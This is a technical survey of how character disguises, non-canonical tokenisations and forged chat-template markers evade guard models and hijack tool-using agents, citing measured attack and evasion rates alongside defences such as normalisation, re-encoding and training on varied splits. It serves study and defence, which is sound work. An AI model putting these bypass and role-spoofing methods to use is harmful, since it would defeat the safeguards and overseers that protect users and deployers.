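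The form NFD separates letters from their accents, and NFC separates and then recombines them. NFKD and NFKC do the same, respectively, and also replace compatibility variants with the plain characters.

| Input | Code points | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| e plus a combining accent | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+00E9 |
| Full-width a | U+FF41 | unchanged | U+0061 |
| The joined letters ﬁ | U+FB01 | unchanged | U+0066 U+0069 |
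| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | unchanged | unchanged |

NFKC does not change the Cyrillic а to the Latin a because Unicode defines no equivalence between them. They belong to different alphabets, although they look alike. The difference is more obvious with Cyrillic В, which looks like the Latin B but stands for the sound v and has the lower-case form в. Software that merged such pairs everywhere would damage Russian text.

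NFKC normalisation converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, but it changes neither Cyrillic letters nor the zero-width space. Developers sometimes expect it to do more. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections in web content, describes this kind of normalisation as removing zero-width characters and common look-alike tricks. In the benchmark, normalisation added less than 0.5% to the processing time, so speed is no reason to leave it out.

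### The table of confusable characters

A program needs a separate table to match Latin and Cyrillic look-alikes. Unicode publishes one with its standard on security mechanisms, Technical Standard 39. The table assigns each character a representative of its look-alike group. A program replaces the characters in two strings with their representatives and treats the strings as confusable if the results are identical, as they are for the two spellings of "banana".

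That result works for comparing strings but not as input to a model. The table replaces m with r followed by n, because the two look alike in many fonts, so "summer" becomes "surnrner". A filter that passes converted text to a classifier needs a smaller table, limited to non-Latin characters that resemble Latin ones.

Even the smaller table causes problems in multilingual text. The Russian word она ("she") would become a Latin o, a Cyrillic н and a Latin a. The word оса ("wasp") would become the Latin letters "oca". A guard model that can process Russian might then miss an abusive Russian message because its preprocessing had garbled the words. One remedy is to convert only words that mix alphabets, which repairs the altered "banana" and leaves both Russian words alone.

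A filter can also keep the original text and check it alongside the converted version. The filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) checks its 93 search patterns against four versions of each input, including the unaltered text and a version that has gone through NFKD and a conversion of look-alike letters to Latin. If the conversion garbles a phrase, the phrase is still intact in the unaltered text. However, checking every pattern against four versions makes accidental matches more likely.

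How much the table helps depends on the classifier behind it. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) tested two detectors of e-mail fraud on messages with altered characters. The first, which applied decision trees to hand-designed features, caught 93.12% with a full look-alike table and 50.72% with an empty one. The second, a simpler model based on word frequencies, did about as well with the full table (98.55%) as with the empty one (98.91%). Developers of the first kind of detector have to keep the table up to date, since any look-alike missing from it goes through unchanged.

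*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, combines several of these steps before tokenising. It converts look-alikes using a table of Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and decorative Latin letters, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, removes accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and tidies the spacing. Removing accents is fine for a detector of English text but would damage text in other languages. In Unicode the Russian letter й is и plus a combining mark, so мой ("my", with a singular noun) would become мои ("my", with a plural one).

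The same paper found that the stage at which developers normalise text matters more than whether they do it. An earlier version of the detector normalised both its training data and the texts it later judged, which removed the altered examples the classifier could have learned from. The final version trains on raw text and normalises only the texts it judges.

*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a method that needs no table. It measures the average number of characters per token, because disguised text breaks into unusually many short pieces. The sentence "tiktoken is great!" has 18 characters in six tokens, an average of three. A heavily disguised version would score much lower, but so does ordinary text in some languages. The nine-character Japanese greeting in OpenAI's guide takes eight tokens, or about 1.1 characters each, so the threshold for flagging text would have to differ by language.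 The measure also works better against heavy disguise than against TokenBreak, because one extra letter in a long message barely changes the average.

### How guard models perform on altered text

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six guards with 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, each altered in twelve ways. Their evasion rates count every altered sample that a guard passed as harmless, including those it would have missed unaltered. The table therefore shows the average evasion rates beside the share of unaltered samples each guard missed, calculated from the paper's baseline detection rates.

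| Guard | Injections missed, original | Injections missed, altered | Jailbreaks missed, original | Jailbreaks missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 1.3% | 51.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 10.3% | 60.2% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% | 0% | 73.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | not tested | not tested |
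| Nvidia NeMo Guard | not tested | not tested | 12.8% | 72.5% |

Comparing these results with those on the original samples changes the ranking. Protect AI's first version has the second-highest evasion rate for injections, but mostly because it also missed many unaltered ones. The alterations added only about 16 percentage points. Meta's Prompt Guard caught almost all the original samples, but the alterations cut its detection rate by 70 points.

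Both of those guards and Protect AI v2 belong to the DeBERTa family, which the TokenBreak paper lists as using Unigram. Injections evade them at rates from 20% to 77%, so a Unigram tokeniser does not reliably protect a guard once changes to the text go beyond added letters.

Protect AI v2's result is better than it looks because the average includes one method, out of twelve, that got past every guard every time. That method hides the entire text in invisible characters attached to an emoji. If the average weights all twelve methods equally, v2 missed about 13% of the injections altered by the other eleven, compared with 15.9% of the injections in their original spelling. It may have learned to treat odd-looking text as suspicious in itself. Deleting the invisible characters before v2 checks the text would remove much of what still got through.

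These rates cover only the first of the two conditions. Hackett and colleagues checked whether altered prompts still worked on a language model, but they acknowledge that this needs more rigorous measurement. They informed the vendors between February 2024 and April 2025, so newer versions of the guards may do better.

Basic normalisation would probably have been enough in some cases. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested two widely used open guards, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on harmful prompts written in full-width letters. Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 out of 100 and WildGuard blocked none. NFKC normalisation turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, so a single line of code that applies it before WildGuard reads the text should restore the guard's usual performance.

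The same paper found a kind of failure that cleaner tokens might not fix, in which a guard's internal activity registers a prompt as harmful but the guard does not block it. The researchers detected this by training a simple classifier, known as a probe, on the guard's internal activity. With zero-width characters in the text, the failure occurred in about 8 of 100 cases for Llama Guard 3 and about 7 for WildGuard. For look-alike letters, the rate was too low to distinguish from zero.

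### Training on noise and using larger models

Some developers add altered text to the training data instead. The training data for *AprielGuard* (2025), for instance, included typos, random character changes and digits in place of letters. One test of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guard evaluated extensively on Russian, imitates typing with the keyboard set to the wrong language. An early version missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered in this way, although its training data had included a similar alteration that treated a few Cyrillic letters differently. After the developers matched the two alterations and rebalanced the training data, the rate fell to 12.5%. The two versions also differ in other ways, so these changes may not account for the whole improvement. The early result also suggests that training on altered text may carry over poorly to alterations that differ even slightly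 from those in the training data.

It also causes more false alarms. The released version flagged 13.9% of altered harmless requests, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. During development, reducing misses on altered text repeatedly increased false alarms on it, and vice versa.

A larger guard is not necessarily more robust. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on 900 Polish texts and on copies with 1 to 20 random changes each, such as typos, missing accents and scanning errors. The scores are macro F1, which combines misses and false alarms. A perfect guard would score 1, and one that labelled every text in this test unsafe would score 0.438.

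| Model | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, fine-tuned on the project's Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on the same Polish data | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o-mini, without examples | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4.1, without examples | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |

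HerBERT is a small language model trained on Polish. It had an advantage over the general-purpose models because the project's training data resembled the test. Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on the same examples, so they do not explain why it lost 0.107 points while HerBERT lost only 0.014. HerBERT's training on Polish may explain the difference, since informal Polish often omits accents. HerBERT did much worse on an English translation of the test, so it would not suit a multilingual service.

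The large models of 2026 are far better at recognising an injection in its original form. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five of them, including GPT-6 Astra, with several specialised systems. The large models found 95% to 98% of the instructions hidden in the output of software tools. The two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2 found 64% and 11%, even after the researchers adjusted the detection thresholds.

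Look-alike letters still had some effect in a separate test on harmful requests. Each of the five large models passed look-alike versions of some requests that it had flagged in ordinary spelling. Only JEV, a specialised judge that returns probabilities instead of text, passed none. Some of these passes may be due to chance, because the large models changed their verdict on 4% to 8.6% of requests when the researchers sent the same text again.

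Chinese writing allows disguises that neither NFKC nor a table of Latin look-alikes can undo. The character 加 ("add") consists of 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"), and a writer can put these side by side or use the Japanese letters カ and ロ, which look much the same. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese posts altered in both ways. Human readers identified the original character 99% of the time. The alterations raised the models' miss rate for harmful posts by 6.1 percentage points and their false-alarm rate by 4.7.

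The models also reversed 24.3% of their correct decisions on the original posts. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right, and part of the change is instability. Warning the models in the prompt that the text might contain disguised characters helped very little. On a balanced subset of the posts, the warning raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct when foreign look-alikes replaced letters from 76.2% to 77.6%. Showing the models an image of the text helped with foreign look-alikes but tended to make split characters harder to handle. The researchers advise against blocking text just because it looks unusual, since dialect, creative typography and mixed scripts are common in harmless writing.

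## One string, many tokenisations: what models do with splits they were not trained on

Every disguise described so far changed the text, if only by one invisible character. An attacker can also leave the text unchanged and alter only how it is split into tokens. Llama 3's tokeniser splits "penguin" into p / enguin, but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so peng / uin is also a valid split. This alternative is called a non-canonical tokenisation. A careful reader can spot the extra letter that TokenBreak needs to change the split, but can't spot a non-canonical tokenisation, because it decodes to the same text as the usual one.

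### Counting the alternatives

Take the word "lowest" and a toy vocabulary that contains its six letters plus lo, low, es and est. There are three ways to build "low" (low, lo / w and l / o / w) and three ways to build "est". No token spans the boundary between w and e, so each version of the first half can go with each version of the second. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 tokenisations:

| Tokenisation | Tokens | Distance from the canonical one |
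|---|---|---|
| low / est (canonical) | 2 | 0 |
| lo / w / est | 3 | 2 |
| low / es / t | 3 | 2 |
| l / o / w / est | 4 | 3 |
| low / e / s / t | 4 | 3 |
| lo / w / es / t | 4 | 4 |
| l / o / w / es / t | 5 | 5 |
| lo / w / e / s / t | 5 | 5 |
| l / o / w / e / s / t | 6 | 6 |

The last column uses the edit distance defined in *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025), which is the number of tokens one must insert to turn the canonical sequence into the other one. Deletions don't count. To get lo / w / est, one deletes "low" and inserts "lo" and "w", so the distance is 2. The distance can never exceed the number of characters.

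Two copies of "lowest" in a row have 9 × 9 = 81 tokenisations, and ten copies have about 3.5 billion. The number also grows exponentially with real vocabularies. BPE makes each longer token by joining two shorter ones, which normally stay in the vocabulary, so each longer token can appear either whole or as that pair. A text with 20 of these longer tokens has at least 2²⁰ tokenisations, or just over a million, and usually far more.

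### How much models understand

Models are almost always trained on canonical tokenisations, but Geh and colleagues found that tokenisations close to the canonical one did little harm to accuracy. They tested small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, with 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters respectively, on 15 multiple-choice questions, such as the number of eggs in a carton of a dozen and the capital of the Brazilian state of Acre. For each question, they drew 128 random tokenisations at each distance from the canonical one and checked whether the model gave the correct answer the highest probability. Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew. The test is very small, though, because all these tokenisations come from the same 15 questions.

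In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with 20 benchmarks and three instruction-tuned models. Their random tokenisations only cut canonical tokens into smaller pieces, so they could include p / eng / uin, if those pieces are in the vocabulary, but never peng / uin. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
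|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages overstate how well the weakest model performed. OLMo-2's score on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 77.0% to 39.6% under random splits. It kept 51% of its original score, but most of these questions have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%.

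Sometimes an unusual split even improves a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 / 000 / 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as people do when they write 1,000,000, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The same researchers traced this tolerance to instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on example requests and answers. Before that stage, models given single-character input continued it with garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear", although they could still recognise the words. When asked to repeat an oddly split word, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. But neither could reliably tell an odd split from a spelling mistake (their accuracy was 48.2% and 55.8%, where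 guessing gives 50%). Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions process the input as badly misspelled text. The base model continues in the same style, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models internally rebuild whole words from the fragments, in the early layers for Gemma and more gradually for Qwen and Llama. Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through its training in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. The internal differences between tokenisations of the same prompt shrank in nearly every layer but never disappeared, and in the final layer they grew. A model can therefore recover the words from an unusual split and still respond differently than it would to the standard one.

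Results for English do not carry over to all languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that random splits lowered scores by an average of about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Zheng and colleagues' figure for the same Llama model implies a loss of only 12%, although on different benchmarks. Scores fell most in languages whose words the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters, leaving few other splits to test.

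### Why refusals may depend on the split

Geh and colleagues found that non-canonical tokenisations weakened refusals of harmful requests on all three of their models, though to different degrees. In their explanation, pretraining covers so much text that the model learns to associate a word's meaning with many of its possible splits. Later safety training uses far less data and presents harmful requests only in canonical form. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual split without connecting it to the refusals it learned.

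This is plausible, but the paper does not test it directly, and the amount of data can't be the full explanation. Instruction tuning is also a short, late stage, and according to Zheng and colleagues, the main skill it teaches, answering fluently, does carry over to unfamiliar splits. Perhaps refusals carry over less well because safety training contains few harmful requests that look misspelled.

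Some earlier evidence comes from research on using unusual splits as a defence. Many automated jailbreaks add a string of apparent gibberish to a request, and the string works only as a particular combination of tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed breaking that combination by re-splitting the whole prompt at random, which might turn "studying" into study / ing. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the tokeniser skipped 40% of its merges.

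| Model | With attack string, normal split | With attack string, re-split | Plain request, normal split | Plain request, re-split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Re-splitting weakened the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco, but half of the attempts still succeeded. It also made plain harmful requests slightly more successful on those two models, which the paper interpreted as evidence that they refuse less reliably when the normal split is disrupted. The evidence at this setting is weak. The success rate of plain harmful requests nearly doubled from a low base on Vicuna, barely rose on Guanaco, and fell on Falcon. But Falcon already answered most harmful requests, so there were few refusals for re-splitting to disrupt.

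The defence also made ordinary answers worse. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, dropped from 54.4% to 47.6%. Researchers nonetheless still use re-splitting as a standard baseline for comparing other defences. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tested it on 59 small models against eleven kinds of attack, and for most models the average success rate of the attacks fell to about 20%. For the StableLM models it remained higher, at 20% to 60%. Part of the protection came from models misreading the prompt. One read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant reply. The same misreading will also garble legitimate questions, and the defence should become less effective as models get better at reading unusual splits.

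### Who could exploit this

An attacker who can supply only text cannot choose how it is split, so exploiting this weakness requires submitting token numbers directly. Some services allow this. OpenAI's completions interface accepts lists of token numbers, but its documentation names only three older models: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. The same option appears in Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* and in the documentation of Cerebras, another company that runs models for its customers.

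People who run an open model gain the least from this attack, since fine-tuning the model to stop refusing is more thorough than searching for a split that works for each request. The weakness matters more where a company keeps the weights private, relies on the model's refusals and accepts input as token numbers. Even there, Geh and colleagues' method needs the model's output probabilities, which many proprietary services restrict.

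A dishonest provider could exploit the same ambiguity to overcharge its customers. Many services charge by the token, and a customer who receives only text can't see how many tokens the model produced. In the toy vocabulary, a provider could generate "lowest" as two tokens and bill for six. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this would let a provider advertise a lower price per token and still collect the same revenue. The more the provider inflates the count, the less likely the model is to have generated the reported sequence. The paper therefore suggests that providers also report the probability of each token, so that customers can dispute a bill.

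### Text-only input and re-encoding

The simplest defence is to accept only text as input, rather than tokens. Geh and colleagues object that some customers need token-level access, for example to fine-tune models, and that the restriction doesn't protect open models.

To keep accepting token numbers, a service can turn them back into text and tokenise that text again. The model then receives the canonical split, whatever split the customer sent. Geh and colleagues call this a complete solution only if each token corresponds to a different string, which is rarely the case. They count 8,381 conflicting pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both stand for the letter q. These duplicates seem a weak security objection, because re-encoding still replaces an odd split with the canonical one. They matter to a customer with a legitimate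 reason to send one of the duplicates, since re-encoding may swap it for the other. The server also has to ensure that ordinary text spelling out a special token is not converted into the real token.

Models themselves sometimes produce non-canonical sequences. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that generates "HAVING" as H / AVING, although the tokeniser splits the same text as HAV / ING. This causes a practical problem when developers train an agent on its own output. If they store the output as text and re-encode it later, they adjust the model using tokens it never generated, which can make training unstable. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can therefore return the original token numbers along with the text. Miles, a training system described in LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), avoids re-encoding by keeping the earlier token numbers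 on the server and tokenising only the newly added messages.

Agent developers thus want to preserve exactly what the defence would erase. A server can meet both aims if it stores the model's own tokens, as Miles does, and re-encodes everything that comes from outside. A service would be at risk if it sent token numbers to its customers and accepted them back unchecked as conversation history. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* proposes avoiding the conflict by giving every non-canonical output a probability of zero. Re-encoding the model's output would then change nothing. One version of the method works with existing models, and the other requires training.

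### Training on varied splits

The remaining option for open models is to train them on many splits of the same text. Kudo introduced this method for translation in 2018, before the attack existed, and called it subword regularisation. Each time a sentence appears in training, the Unigram tokeniser picks one of its possible splits at random, favouring the more likely ones. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) adapted the method to BPE by skipping each merge with a small probability, usually 10%. If the program skips the merge of "lo" and "w", "lowest" becomes lo / w / est. After training, the tokeniser applies all merges as usual, so speed and cost stay the same for users.

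Steger, Li and colleagues tested whether such training protects a model against splits chosen to mislead it (*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, 2026). They fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 94% of questions correctly with canonical splits, about 64% with random splits and 6.1% with misleading ones. Accuracy on the misleading splits rose to 69.6% when the training data contained splits drawn uniformly from all those at a set edit distance from the canonical one.

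How developers split the training text affects how well a model handles unfamiliar splits. A simpler method, StochasTok, repeatedly cuts one token into two. It can never turn "revolution" into re / vol / ution, because the first cut would have to leave "revol" or "volution" as a token, and neither is in the vocabulary. Models trained with this method coped well with random splits but less well with misleading ones, some of which were unlike any they had seen in training.

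Questions about letters are an unusually hard test. In a separate experiment without fine-tuning, random splits lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 13.6 percentage points on the letter questions but only 1.9 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Fine-tuning therefore probably has less to repair on ordinary tasks. Ghosh and Jyothi found that light fine-tuning on varied splits of English text alone also made models more robust in other languages.

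At least one large model, DeepSeek-V3, has had a little training on alternative splits. Its tokeniser has tokens that combine punctuation with a line break, which can cause errors when a prompt doesn't end with a line break. The developers therefore split some of these tokens at random during training (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). This training covers far too narrow a range of tokens to affect how the model handles a re-split request.

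Steger and colleagues and Ghosh and Jyothi measured correct answers, so their results don't show whether varied splits would also make refusals more reliable. The 2023 paper on re-splitting had suggested fine-tuning with BPE-dropout for that purpose. Geh and colleagues suspect that a full solution would have to bring safety into pretraining, which would cost far more. Trying fine-tuning first would also test their explanation. If refusals became reliable after fine-tuning on harmful requests in many splits, the original safety training was probably too narrow, and developers could correct that without repeating pretraining.

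## Forged chat markers: when data can imitate the boundary between speakers

Many tokenisers let an attacker who can supply only text produce the special tokens that separate one message from the next. If a web page contains the strings for these tokens, the model can receive the page as several messages, one of which appears to come from the user or the application's developer.

### How a typed marker becomes a special token

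The chat template first joins a conversation's messages into one string, in which each special token is written as a short piece of text called a marker. The tokeniser then finds the markers and replaces each with its reserved number before splitting the rest of the string. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the twelve-character marker that opens a message becomes one special token, instead of the six tokens it would take as ordinary text.

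The search covers the whole string, including any text from outside. Suppose a template opens each message with #NEW#, which has the reserved number 900, and a recipe page contains "soup #NEW# bread".

| How the tokeniser treats the page | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Markers count everywhere | soup / 900 / bread |
| Markers count only in the template | soup / # / NEW / # / bread |

If the tokeniser recognises markers anywhere in the text, a marker on the page becomes the same token that the template would have written, and nothing in the sequence shows that it came from the page. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that vLLM handled six real markers this way in both users' messages and tool results.

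*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compares forged chat markers with SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless website builds a database command by placing whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the data and runs the rest as a command. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as part of the command. A tokeniser can enforce the same separation for special tokens. But a language model has learned from examples to recognise who is speaking, rather than following fixed rules as a database does, so text that merely resembles a marker may still mislead it.

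In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much forged markers help an attacker. They tested six open-weight models on three parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out tasks and some tool results contain hostile instructions. The average attack success rate rose from 5.18% with plain-text instructions to 32.05% when the researchers wrapped the instructions in each model's own chat markers. The rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 6.1% to 19.3% for Grok-2, whose template has only light separators.

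### Why the usual setting leaves so many tokenisers open

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested how many tokenisers allow this. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenisers would not load without running the developer's own code. They then put marker strings into a user's message for each of the remaining 256 models, and every tokeniser produced reserved numbers in its output.

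The usual remedy is split_special_tokens, a setting in Hugging Face's tokeniser software that makes the tokeniser treat special tokens as ordinary text. With this setting on, 145 of the 256 tokenisers (56.6%) still let at least one marker through. The setting affects only tokens that the tokeniser's configuration registers as special, and developers often register the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. One plausible reason is that software commonly drops special tokens when it converts a model's output to text, and an agent program needs the tool-call markers to detect when to run a tool.

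| Model family | Tokenisers tested | Still forgeable with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

The setting therefore fails on the markers that separate a downloaded web page from the rest of the conversation, which are the ones that matter most to agents.

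Zhan and colleagues found the same gap but counted differently. They collected 400 much-downloaded chat models and grouped those whose tokenisers behave identically, which left 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these (49%), the setting missed at least one tool or reasoning marker. Of the 400 models, 255 (64%) use one of these 33 configurations, a different count from Yang and colleagues' 256. The percentage of models is higher because popular families such as Qwen share a configuration across many models.

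The two audits also used different criteria. Yang and colleagues counted any token that a model's template writes. Zhan and colleagues counted a token only if typing its string into a message added it to a prompt that would otherwise lack it. Both audits found that the setting covers the Llama and gpt-oss models they checked.

### How much the special token adds

ChatInject's result does not explain why forged markers work. Adding them changes both the text and the tokens, and Chang and colleagues accessed the models through an outside service, so they could not see whether the markers were encoded as special tokens. Their other tests give mixed evidence. When they wrote the markers in look-alike characters, the success rate on Qwen-3 and gpt-oss fell to exactly the level of plain text, as one would expect if the attack depended on special tokens. Yet markers from the gpt-oss template, which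 Qwen's tokeniser treats as ordinary text, still raised the rate on Qwen-3 from 17.5% to 36.0%.

Zhan and colleagues separated the two explanations by holding the text fixed. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool result contains an instruction to call a tool of the attacker's choice. They encoded each prompt in two ways, once with the forged markers as special tokens and once with the same characters as ordinary tokens. The ordinary encoding is 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might itself affect a model. To rule that out, they split ordinary words elsewhere in the special-token version until the two versions were equally long. This padding changed the attack's success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

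| Model | Attacker's aim | Special tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | No markers | Value of the special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | harmful action | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | harmful action | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
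| GLM-4.5 | data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | harmful action | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |

On three of the four model families, the special tokens added 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, forged markers made of ordinary tokens did worse than no markers.

Qwen3-8B is the exception, apparently because it writes out its reasoning before it acts and can infer from the text that a new message is supposed to have begun. With reasoning switched off, the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gain from using special tokens instead rose from 8.1 to 49.8 percentage points.

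A further experiment traced the effect to the input embedding. The researchers kept the token sequence the same and replaced only the vector that the model looked up at each forged marker, which an attacker limited to text could not do. On Llama-3.1, the success rate stayed at 96.1% with the vector of a different special token, chosen because its vector was trained (some reserved tokens hardly occur in training). The rate was only 58.4% with the average vector of the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker. But the vector of the most similar ordinary token gave 98.4%, as high as the marker's own vector, so the effect on this model does not depend on using a reserved token's vector. On Qwen3-8B, no ordinary vector had this effect.

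Models seem to acquire their preference for special tokens during instruction tuning, when these tokens appear only at real boundaries between messages. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage and found that all three favoured the special tokens only afterwards.

Special tokens raised attack success rates less in AgentDojo, where an attack has to succeed over a complete task. The average increase was 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. But attacks of every kind succeed less often in AgentDojo, so a few points can be a large share of the success rate. On its banking tasks, encoding the markers as ordinary text cut the success rate on Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%.

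#### The much lower estimate in Nameless Tokenization

Yang and colleagues tested five models on simple tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, using text that also contained an instruction to print a certain code. The system message only described the task. The models followed the instruction in 62.4% of cases when it had no marker, 92.8% when it came after a forged user message in ordinary tokens, and 99.9% when the forged message used special tokens. The appearance of the markers therefore raised the success rate by 30.4 percentage points, while the special tokens added only 7.1.

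That average comes almost entirely from one model, Ministral-3-8B, which showed a difference of 32.8 points. The other four showed almost no difference because they already followed the instruction in at least 98% of cases when the markers were ordinary text, so special tokens could add at most 2 points. With a differently worded instruction, the special tokens lowered the success rate by an average of 1.2 points.

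The researchers then added a warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Model | No warning, ordinary tokens | No warning, special tokens | Warning, ordinary tokens | Warning, special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.0% | 99.7% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 67.2% | 100.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
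| Qwen-3.8-27B | 98.0% | 100.0% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

With the warning, the special tokens' average benefit to the attacker rose to about 26 points, and Llama and Ministral accounted for nearly all of it. Almost every attack on Gemma failed once the warning was added, while the warning did not change how GPT-OSS-20B behaved.

The two papers disagree mainly because they put the hostile text in different places. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result, and models are trained not to follow instructions there. A forged boundary moved the instruction into a role whose instructions the model follows. In Yang and colleagues' first test, the text was already in the user's message, so a forged boundary added very little. The warning reduced that message's authority, and the forged boundary then helped much more. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in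 both papers, and its results fit this account well. Special tokens added 0.3 points without the warning, 48.3 with it, and 50 to 58 in tool results.

#### The experiment that found no effect

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had earlier concluded that special tokens hardly matter. When they split forged markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the markers' brackets cut the probability to 0.05%. They inferred that the attack depends on text that looks like tags.

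Zhan and colleagues applied the same split to their own cases. On Qwen3-8B, the probability again fell only slightly, by 0.14 percentage points, but the attack's success rate fell by 54 points when the model generated complete answers. The probability had been above 99% in every case, so it had almost no room to fall. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell by 40 points.

This isn't an exact repetition, because Deng and colleagues describe the probability that the model begins a tool call, whereas Zhan and colleagues wrote the beginning of the call themselves and measured which tool the model named next. Zhan and colleagues' measure can't detect when the model would have called no tool, so an attack can fail this way while the measured probability stays near 100%.

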